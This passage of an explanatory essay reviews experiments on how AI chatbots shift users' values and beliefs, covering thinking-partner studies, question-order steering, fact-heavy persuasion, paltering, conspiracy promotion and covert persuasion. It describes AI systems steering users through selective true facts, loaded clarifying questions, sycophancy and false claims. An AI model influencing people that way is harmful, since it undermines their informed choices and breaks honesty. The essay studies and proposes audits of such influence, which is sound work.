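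Li and colleagues infer from the last row that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". The row can't support the claim about steering because it doesn't show which way users moved. As with assistants A, B and C in the earlier example, the average would be the same whether users' movements cancelled out or all went toward support for the policy.

The paper says much less about the direction of opinion change. Over the whole session, participants across all conditions moved an average of 0.34 points toward opposing facial recognition and 0.33 points toward opposing the Medicaid requirement. Their average view on public broadcasting stayed about the same. Li and colleagues report that the direction of change did not differ between conditions. This is the right comparison, and it is some evidence against the chatbot having a large, lasting effect on which way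 opinions moved, but they give no separate averages for the three conditions and no confidence intervals. They also give no directional result for the period immediately after the chat, when the chatbot's influence was easiest to separate from that of other people.

There is little sign that the chatbot pulled users toward the middle, which could have shifted the average. After the chat, users' ratings were 0.06 points further from the midpoint than video watchers' ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot could still have moved some people toward the middle and others away from it, or moved both sides toward the same answer.

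Researchers could run a better test without recruiting new participants. For each policy, they could take the average change in rating between the first and second surveys, keeping the plus or minus sign, and subtract the change among video watchers. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.14 points for all policies combined and about ±0.24 points for one policy. They should analyze each policy separately, since a tilt toward one policy could cancel out a tilt against another. They could also compare the objections the chatbot raised to supporters with those it raised to opponents, to see whether one side heard better arguments.

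Results from a chatbot that takes sides would be a useful comparison. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed with them. They then discussed with another person whether economic growth can help protect the environment. To test for directional shift, researchers would also want a chatbot that favours the same answer with every user. If they couldn't detect its influence in the ratings, they couldn't use those ratings to show that a supposedly neutral chatbot had no influence.

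### When no group discussion follows

Everyone in Li and colleagues' experiment then talked with two other people. Video watchers moved 0.70 points during that discussion and chatbot users 0.55, so the totals ended up close. Li and colleagues suggest the chatbot gave people some of the experience of a discussion in advance.

Most people who ask an assistant for advice don't join a group discussion afterwards. Someone who talks through a job offer and then emails the employer, for example, acts on the opinion they hold when the chat ends. In the experiment, before the group discussion, 13.8% of chatbot users had switched between for, neutral and against, compared with 6.4% of video watchers. The similar totals at the end don't show whether those extra changes were good ones, or which way they went.

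de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, argue that a group should do the real criticism. In their proposal, people first form their own ideas, then use a language model to express them better, and finally let it question them as a rehearsal for the group. They even recommend that the model affirm people's reasoning a little before challenging it, so that they defend it with more energy. This mild sycophancy may do no harm if opponents are waiting to pick the argument apart. A lone user might just leave more confident.

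Other people provide a check only if some of them disagree. In the one-sided groups, views became more extreme during the discussion, moving from 2.08 to 2.39 on the 0-to-3 scale, while in mixed groups they barely changed. An assistant could encourage the person with the job offer to talk to their partner, who would certainly raise points the assistant had missed. But the partner would rather stay, so even that suggestion isn't neutral.

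## Thinking-partner chatbots that shifted users' values

Someone deciding whether to move for a job may have to weigh ambition against commitment to a partner. A chatbot could affect that decision just by making ambition feel more important for a while, without changing what the person believes about the job or the partner. Google DeepMind's experiment relied on ratings of agreement with a policy, which wouldn't necessarily reveal such a shift in values. Rahman and colleagues looked for one by measuring people's values before and after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

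### Three dilemmas, with a chatbot for the second

The 200 participants, all American adults, went through the same routine three times. They read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person who had posted it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The three dilemmas, which came in varying order, were:

- whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city when one's partner likes the current city
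- whether an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship should become a personal trainer, as he wants, or study law to protect the family's reputation, as his stepfather wants
- whether a 23-year-old should move two hours away when he pays half the family's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability

Nobody had help with the first or third dilemma. Before giving advice on the second, 150 participants talked to one of the three chatbots, 50 to each. They saw it labeled a "thinking partner" and weren't told whose model it was. All three models had the same instructions to help participants reason without advocating values, recommending anything or settling the dilemma. The instructions didn't mention any particular value.

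Every conversation opened with the same prewritten message asking what was most worth weighing, so participants couldn't start by stating a view that the chatbot might then agree with. After that they typed freely, and could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes.

The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. The researchers had assembled it from the three models' summaries of the post, and it added no new considerations. This is a stricter comparison than an irrelevant video, because the readers also saw AI-written text about the dilemma.

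### How the questionnaire separates personal from social values

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that people rank against one another. It describes people who care about different things, and participants rate how much each description resembles them, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues split its 57 descriptions into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same one twice. In each set, 17 of the descriptions count toward four groups of values.

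| Group | Examples | Side | Descriptions in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change (O) | independence, novelty | Personal | 4 |
| Self-enhancement (E) | achievement, power | Personal | 3 |
| Conservation (C) | security, tradition | Social | 5 |
| Self-transcendence (T) | care for others, fairness | Social | 5 |

The main score is the average rating on the personal side minus the average rating on the social side:

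(4O + 3E)/7 - (5C + 5T)/10

Suppose someone's averages are 4 for openness, 3 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.8 for self-transcendence. The personal side averages 3.57 and the social side 4.5, so the score is -0.93. If self-enhancement rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the score becomes -0.5, a shift of 0.43 points toward personal focus. If the person instead rates everything half a point higher, the score stays the same.

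### A shift toward personal focus

All four groups began on the social side, with average scores between -0.29 and -0.47. After the second dilemma, the chatbot users had moved to the personal side.

| Chatbot | Shift compared with readers of the fixed text | d | p, corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.429 | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude | 0.384 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini | 0.312 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

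The ranking of the three chatbots means little, since the experiment could not reliably detect differences between them smaller than about 0.37 points.

More than half of the shift for each chatbot came from self-enhancement. Relative to each person's average rating, self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more among chatbot users than among readers. It has a weight of 3/7 in the main score, so this contributed about 0.23 to 0.25 points. Unadjusted ratings of self-transcendence fell by 0.2 points at most, so participants were mainly reporting more interest in achievement and power rather than much less concern for other people.

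By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, chatbot users' shifts were within 0.1 points of the readers', and none was statistically significant. Chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points since the second dilemma, while readers' scores had risen by 0.11. The published changes imply that chatbot users still finished roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points above their starting scores, and readers about 0.2 points above theirs. The rise in readers' scores therefore closed part of the gap. Advising people on dilemmas like these may gradually bring personal interests to mind. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a lingering difference of 0.2 points.

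Chatbot users' values had not clearly moved closer to one another, compared with readers' values, until after the third dilemma, when the two groups' averages no longer differed. The users had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but not detectably in which values they ranked highest.

The experiment offers little sign that the chatbots deepened anyone's thinking, though it wasn't designed to measure this. The closest measure is how much the sentences in a person's advice differed in meaning. ChatGPT users' sentences differed less than readers' did, which suggests a narrower range of ideas. Claude and Gemini users' sentences also differed less, but those results could be due to chance. Focused advice isn't necessarily shallow, since a person may consider six things and write about the two that matter most. Still, a developer could not cite these results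 as evidence that a thinking partner makes people consider more.

Participants also rated the chatbots on measures such as trustworthiness, likeability and the quality of the replies. Most ratings were favourable, but they did not predict whose values shifted. Together they accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance (p = 0.131). Participants who read the fixed text liked it almost as much. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest link between ratings and shifts, but a developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would probably not have noticed the change in users' values.

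### Why a shift that lasts minutes can matter

People's values usually change over years, but which values are most active varies from one situation to the next. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values active at the moment of choice best predict that choice, and people often consult an assistant at that moment. If our job-seeker accepts the offer as soon as the chat ends, they act before their heightened ambition has had time to fade. If they sleep on it, the chat may make no difference. A reminder to take an evening before replying can favour staying, as we saw, but it would at least give this kind of influence time to wear off.

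An assistant's records could also preserve a temporary shift in a user's values. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile of someone's values collected right after a conversation may partly reflect that conversation. If an assistant recorded a user as "ambitious" after one chat about a job and framed later advice accordingly, it would keep reinforcing a priority the person had held only briefly.

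The chatbots shifted participants' values in a particular direction, and those values probably influence their conclusions. But the experiment doesn't show that the conclusions changed, because the researchers did not score whether participants told the poster to take the job or turn it down. Someone could rate achievement more highly after the chat and still advise staying.

### Whether the chatbots' emphasis caused it

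Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift came from a slant in the models. Earlier audits found that the output of commercial language models tends to reflect the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which put relatively high weight on autonomy and achievement. If the chatbots said more about the posters' ambitions than about their obligations, users may have come to give ambition more weight too, even though the chatbots stayed neutral on the verdict.

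Each model gave much the same replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, these replies averaged 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for participants' messages. Any slant in a model's replies would therefore have reached nearly all its users. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations in their advice, which matched those conversations more closely than it matched other people's conversations with the same model about the same dilemma.

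However, the paper doesn't report how often the chatbots raised personal and social considerations, so the slant is a guess based on the shift in values it would explain. People who received more text from a chatbot did not shift more, which is weak evidence against a slant whose effect grows with exposure.

Extra reflection could explain the result just as well. The second round took a median of 3.7 minutes longer with a chatbot than with the fixed text. In that time, participants were putting their own thoughts into words, which may lead people to sympathise with the poster's ambitions whatever the chatbot writes. The chatbots, unlike the fixed text, could also raise considerations missing from the post. Some of those may have been good reasons that participants had overlooked, in which case the shift would resemble the one that assistant B caused by correcting a mistake about rent.

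An experiment with three more groups could separate these explanations. One group would spend the same amount of time answering fixed written questions. The other two would talk to chatbots that recommended nothing but deliberately emphasized personal considerations in one group and social considerations in the other. If the writing group shifted as much as the original chatbot users, reflection would be enough to explain the result. If the two slanted chatbots moved people in opposite directions, that would show that emphasis can shift people's values. Counting the considerations raised in the existing transcripts would be cheaper, and would show whether the original chatbots had a slant.

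The agreement between the three chatbots is also weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments, because all three are compared with the same 50 readers. If those readers happened to move unusually little, every shift in the table is too large. The three shifts average about 0.38 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.59 after accounting for the shared group. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and its cause is even less certain.

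Participants were advising strangers, so it is hard to know what would happen with people's own decisions. People who give advice tend to think more about ideals and less about practicalities than people who have to live with the choice. Someone deciding about their own relationship may be harder to sway, but they would probably also talk for longer and reveal more, which would give a sycophantic assistant more to agree with.

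### What other experiments say about neutral chats

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Participants rated each act, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change the rating, and it succeeded. For the other four, the chats were neutral, and the average rating was 5.404 both before and after. This lack of change seems at first to contradict Rahman and colleagues.

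But those neutral chats were about subjects like whether the participant preferred dogs or cats, not about the acts. The result shows that five minutes of small talk on an unrelated subject doesn't change what people think of acts like nepotism. A neutral conversation about nepotism might, but the experiment didn't include one. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, which does match the value-shift experiment.

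Rahman and colleagues also write that a model told to stay neutral can still move people's preferences. They cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 336 Americans rated their support for defence spending from 1 to 8, talked to a chatbot and rated it again. One chatbot argued for cuts, one for increases, and one was told to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone.

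After talking to the neutral chatbot, people's average support fell by 0.252 points (p = 0.007), which just missed the 0.005 threshold that Wise and colleagues had set to allow for multiple tests. The larger problem is that no group answered twice without talking to a chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether the neutral chatbot caused the fall. Support might have fallen by that much anyway, or the neutral chatbot might have caused the whole drop, which was more than half the 0.444-point drop among users of the chatbot that argued for cuts.

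The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its breakdown by political group implies that 24 users of the neutral chatbot raised their rating and 17 lowered it. For the average to fall by 0.252, those 17 would have had to lower their ratings by an average of more than three points. This is possible on an 8-point scale, but unlikely enough to suggest an error. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim.

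Many of the quoted replies to the neutral chatbot are about giving more money to schools or health care, which suggests that the chatbot had asked what else the defence budget could pay for. That question is reasonable, but it prompts users to think of reasons for cuts.

The share of people who change their minds doesn't show whether a chatbot steered them either, because it doesn't show which way they moved. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 31% of people who talked to a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed with them and 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed.

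Emphasis is simpler to test in shopping, because an experimenter can change only the order of a list. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that every form of promotion tested shifted choices toward sponsored products, including listing them higher in a chatbot's reply. Listing them higher had much less effect than having the chatbot recommend them.

### How clarifying questions can decide the outcome

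An assistant can also favour an option through the questions it asks to narrow down what someone wants. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an assistant with its own preferences about what the user should choose. Each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user can sense only how good each group is on average, and picks the best one. The assistant then asks another question about the options in that group, and this repeats until one option is left.

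Suppose our job-seeker has four options, which they would value as follows if they knew each one well:

| Option | Value to the job-seeker |
|---|---|
| Take the new job and move | 7 |
| Take the new job and work remotely | 9 |
| Look for another job nearby | 5 |
| Stay in the current job | 3 |

The assistant might begin by asking whether the job-seeker wants to work for the new employer. The two options with the new employer average 8 and the other two average 4, so the job-seeker says yes. The assistant then asks whether they would rather move or work remotely, and they choose remote work, their best option. The assistant might instead begin by asking, "Do you want to move, or would you prefer something else?" Moving is worth 7, and the other three options average 5.67, so the job-seeker chooses to move, and the conversation ends before remote work comes up. Neither opening question recommends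 anything or contains a false statement.

In this model, the assistant can't lead the user to a final choice that is worse than the average of all the original options, which is 6 here. When a set of options is divided into groups, at least one group must have an average value as high as the whole set's. The user always picks the best group, so the average value of the remaining options never falls. No series of questions could therefore lead this job-seeker to stay in the current job or look for another one nearby. However, an assistant that knew the user's values could lead them to either of the other two options by offering it against "something else".

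In practice, an assistant doesn't know exactly what the user values. Banchio and colleagues show that any fixed order of questions can then serve the assistant's objective badly, and that its best strategy is to suggest single options in a partly random order. The options are not equally likely to come first. If four options were worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 to the company behind the assistant, the paper's formula would give them about a 49%, 43%, 8% and 0% chance of being suggested first. Shuffling the order of considerations makes an assistant fairer only if each side is equally likely to come first, and an auditor would need many conversations to check that.

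In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio applies the idea to an assistant that asks whether a diner wants meat or fish, or somewhere elegant or informal, before suggesting a restaurant. He argues that the most important choice in the conversation is which questions to ask and in what order, and that the assistant makes this choice before the diner answers anything.

The model involved no human participants, and real users are less passive than the user it describes. A job-seeker who has already thought of remote work can bring it up no matter what the assistant asks. The danger is greatest for someone who doesn't yet know the options and is therefore most likely to want help thinking them through.

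## Chatbots that supply facts and arguments

Besides good questions, a job-seeker who has never thought of working remotely needs to be told that it is possible, and perhaps also what flats cost in the new city and how the employer has treated recent recruits. An assistant that supplies such facts also chooses which ones to include, and in experiments on political persuasion, presenting facts changes people's views more than any other technique tested.

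### Why chatbots persuade more when they give more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the policy again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

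The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the general instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

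Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. However, models that made more claims were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims passed a fact-check, but for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% passed when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model trying to produce as many supporting facts as it can runs short of true ones.

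### Chatbots against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the chatbots moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised them by 7p.

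Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is stronger evidence for an effect of quantity than the earlier correlation, because the researchers changed how much the chatbot wrote. But its replies also became shorter and slower, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole difference in persuasiveness.

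The data can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add some weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. That would be steering, because the length of the list reflects how fast the chatbot writes, not how good the case is.

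Users also can't reliably filter out false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. As with the temporary shift in values, people may already have acted under its influence before it faded.

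### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

A chatbot's arguments can move people away from the truth about as much as toward it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

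The researchers fact-checked these theories and found that about nine in ten were false. Yet people who heard the case in favour rated the arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more collaborative than people who heard the case against. Both groups thought the chatbot was about equally unbiased. As in the value-shift experiment, users' ratings would not have revealed the problem.

In another study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories dropped from 23% to 6%. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing in favour. Part of the difference came from the 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but didn't. Often it began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

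When it did argue for the theory, it still had nearly two-thirds of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An assistant could palter about the job by saying that the firm hired 200 people last year and leaving out that it dismissed 180. Checking each claim would not catch this, because the claims are true.

### How true facts can steer

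A simple model shows how much selection can do. Suppose ten facts bear on whether our job-seeker would be glad, a year from now, to have moved. All ten are true, equally strong and independent of one another. Five favour moving, and each of these doubles the odds that the job-seeker would be glad. The other five each halve the odds. If the job-seeker hears f facts in favour and a against, then

odds afterwards = odds before × 2^(f - a)

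Odds of 1 to 1 are a belief of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 are a belief of 4/5, or 80%.

| Facts the job-seeker hears | Odds of being glad | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three for, one against | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One for, three against | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Five for, none against | 32 to 1 | 97% |

An assistant that gives the job-seeker three facts for moving and one against shifts their belief 30 points away from what the full evidence supports, even though it has recommended nothing and said nothing false.

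The job-seeker goes wrong by treating the four facts as a fair sample. If they knew that the assistant would have found three facts for and one against whatever the truth was, they should ignore the count and stay at 50%. The communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Selected facts don't fit neatly into either category, because the job-seeker can inspect the facts they receive but not how the assistant chose them.

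Giving equal numbers of facts solves the problem only when the evidence is equally divided. If seven of the ten facts favoured moving and three didn't, the full set would give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of moving, or 94%. An assistant that gave three on each side would leave out four facts that favoured moving, and the job-seeker would stay at 50%. Writers of balanced medical leaflets face the same problem when a test has one benefit and several harms.

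Choosing facts at random doesn't solve the problem for an individual user either. If an assistant picked four of the original ten facts at random, the tilts would cancel out across many users, but 52% of them would get an uneven set. Facts can also overlap. If two of the three facts in favour were the same salary survey quoted twice, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%, not 80%. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in one conversation probably repeats itself this way fairly often.

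### Whether users supply the missing side

Users could undo some of this by arguing back. Someone who hears three reasons for moving may reply, "Yes, but my partner has only just settled here," adding a consideration the assistant left out.

People seem less inclined to argue back with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI used "but" and "however" less, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were more persuaded.

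Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's mind can't be changed, so they don't try. The results of three variations fit this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants it could be persuaded, and when they asked them to try to persuade it. It disappeared when participants just read a message they couldn't answer. Trust may contribute too. According to Stanford (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to an opposing message if they think an AI wrote it, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

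A user who listens instead of arguing may learn more, since people who defend a first opinion by reflex may think up reasons only to protect it. But a user who only listens depends entirely on which facts and arguments the assistant selects. The experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is for the assistant to say that its summary may be incomplete and offer to revise it if the user objects. A warning may also help, judging by *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a persuasive model.

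### Eight weeks of covert argument against one open conversation

Nearly all these experiments paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

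On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change that could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. On a scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

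One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This explains only part of the gap, because the estimate only doubled, to 0.068, when Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had received an argument. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the covert chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

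So a company would find it hard to shift opinion by slipping arguments into chats about recipes and spreadsheets. This is only limited reassurance for someone who asks an assistant whether to move to another city, because that conversation is already about the decision.

A smaller experiment in the same project comes closer to that situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. Afterwards, users of the favourable version were a modest 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than users of the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Because every participant used a chatbot, we can't tell from this comparison whether the balanced version also changed people's views.

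### Why people can't expect their own belief to move

A researcher might detect steering without reading every transcript by looking for changes of belief that are too predictable. Under Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change beliefs, people can expect new evidence to change their belief, but not in a particular direction on average.

Suppose the job-seeker thinks there is a 60% chance they would be glad to have moved, and is about to hear from someone who used to work for the new employer. If the move would turn out well, there is an 80% chance that her report will be good. If it would turn out badly, the chance is 30%. Now picture 100 such cases. In 60 the move turns out well, and 48 of those come with a good report. In the other 40 it turns out badly, and 12 of those come with a good report. There are therefore 60 good reports, and the move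 turns out well in 48 of those cases, so a good report should raise the job-seeker's belief to 80%. A bad report should lower it to 30%, because the move turns out well in 12 of those 40 cases. Before hearing the report, the job-seeker can expect to end up at

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 30% = 60%

which is where they started. The average has to come out this way. If the job-seeker expected to reach 70% after talking to her, they would already have a reason to be at 70%.

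Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to the reasoning of language models, and counts it as a fault if a model predictably becomes more confident in whatever it already leaned toward. The same test could work for users. Someone who notices that they always come away from these chats keener on their own idea has good reason to distrust the chats. Assistant C's users would notice this pattern if the assistant agreed with whatever they were inclined to do.

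*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) adds a test of how much beliefs move. The uncertainty of a belief p, between 0 and 1, can be measured by p(1 - p), and its movement by the square of each change. For a Bayesian, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. The job-seeker's uncertainty starts at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It becomes 0.16 after a good report and 0.21 after a bad one, which averages 0.18, a fall of 0.06. The average movement is 0.60 × 0.2² + 0.40 × 0.3², which is also 0.06. If a chatbot moves someone from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, the total movement is 0.18, but the person is no more certain than before. One such conversation proves little, but if this kept happening, users would probably be reacting too strongly to each new argument.

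Not everyone agrees that a predictable change in belief is always a mistake. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes someone who is undecided about abortion and gun control and is about to become interested in politics. They know that almost everyone ends up with one party's view on both questions, so they can expect to grow more confident that the two views go together. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst agrees that this breaks the standard rule but thinks that polarization can still have rational causes.

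### Why a predictable shift doesn't prove steering

The martingale rule limits what people can predict about their own beliefs, but a better-informed observer can still predict how those beliefs will change. A developer who has already read the former employee's report and knows that it is good can predict that the job-seeker will go from 60% to 80%. The developer can predict this without anyone having slanted anything, because the developer knows something that the job-seeker is about to learn.

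The same is true of a crowd. If 10,000 people with the same doubts ask about the same employer, they all read the same good report and all move up 20 points. Under the rule, movements average out to zero across all the reports that might have been written, but these people all read the same one. An assistant's users can therefore shift strongly in one direction even when they reason perfectly and the assistant is honest, as when assistant B corrected a widespread mistake about rent.

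In the main trial of *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two political topics, such as immigration or climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and both moved toward progressive views on the topics they had researched. Each of these changes was about the same size in the two groups.

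Someone who knew this result could predict which way the next participant would move, but the result doesn't show that the chatbot steered them, because people who used a search engine moved just as far. Participants may have lacked facts that favour progressive policies, or websites may lean progressive and the chatbots may have learned that lean from them. The comparison shows only that the chatbots added no detectable lean of their own to what people would have found by searching.

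In a second trial, with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made no detectable difference to what people believed. Luettgau and colleagues had the persuasive chatbot argue for a side chosen at random, so pushes toward and away from true statements may have cancelled out in the average. This could explain why the result differs from the large effects in the persuasion experiments.

The rule also applies only to beliefs that can be true or false. It covers whether the job-seeker would be glad to have moved, but not how much they should care about their partner's wishes. No calculation requires values to stay the same on average, so the rule can't be used to judge whether the shift toward personal focus among Rahman and colleagues' participants was a fault.

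For factual beliefs, a better test compares users' final beliefs with what the full evidence supports. The users who heard three facts for moving and one against finished at 80%, which was 30 points too high because all ten facts together supported 50%. The job-seeker who read a good report also finished at 80%, but the report supported that figure.

Real decisions rarely come with an agreed list of all the evidence, but a researcher could still show users the most important facts the assistant left out and then ask for their belief again. In the ten-fact example, the assistant left out two facts for moving and four against. Seeing those six facts would divide the job-seeker's odds by four and bring their belief from 80% back to 50%.

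Costello and colleagues did something similar for ethical reasons. After the first study's chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second chatbot corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. A researcher who tried this with a personal decision would have to check the list of missing facts for slant as carefully as the original conversation.

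## Comparing chatbot influence with deliberative polls

To compare users' beliefs with what the full evidence supports, somebody has to decide what the full evidence is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a process that people already trust to change minds fairly, then checking whether a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction across many questions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens discusses public policy, usually over a weekend, and answers the same survey before and after.

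### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which took place in Dallas in September 2019:

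1. The organisers recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the US, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
2. The voters received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a non-partisan committee had checked it for balance.
3. In Dallas, the organisers randomly divided the voters into groups of about 13. Moderators tried to make sure that the arguments on both sides came up, and gave no hint of their own views.
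4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts with differing opinions.
5. The voters rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. They never voted as a group or tried to reach agreement.

A control group of 844 people answered both surveys but received no briefing and had no organised discussions.

There is good evidence that people learn from deliberative polls. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) describe an Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic. The share of participants who knew how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. In the weeks before a Danish poll on adopting the euro, supporters learned mostly facts that favoured the euro, and opponents learned mostly facts against it. During the weekend of the poll, each side learned the facts it had been avoiding. Across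 the polls Fishkin and Luskin had analysed, the participants who knew the most by the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the overall change in opinion.

### Why the goal isn't to leave opinion unchanged

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that a chatbot's influence on a user should resemble the influence that a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had. They reject the goal of building a chatbot that never moves anyone's opinion, because a model rewarded for keeping views the same might stop people from changing their minds when they want to.

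This standard is appealing because people who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Hewitt and colleagues also think deliberative polls avoid the main dangers of AI influence. Talking to people with other views isn't partisan, balanced briefings and expert panels give participants facts they would otherwise lack, and those who change their minds do so mostly for reasons they accept.

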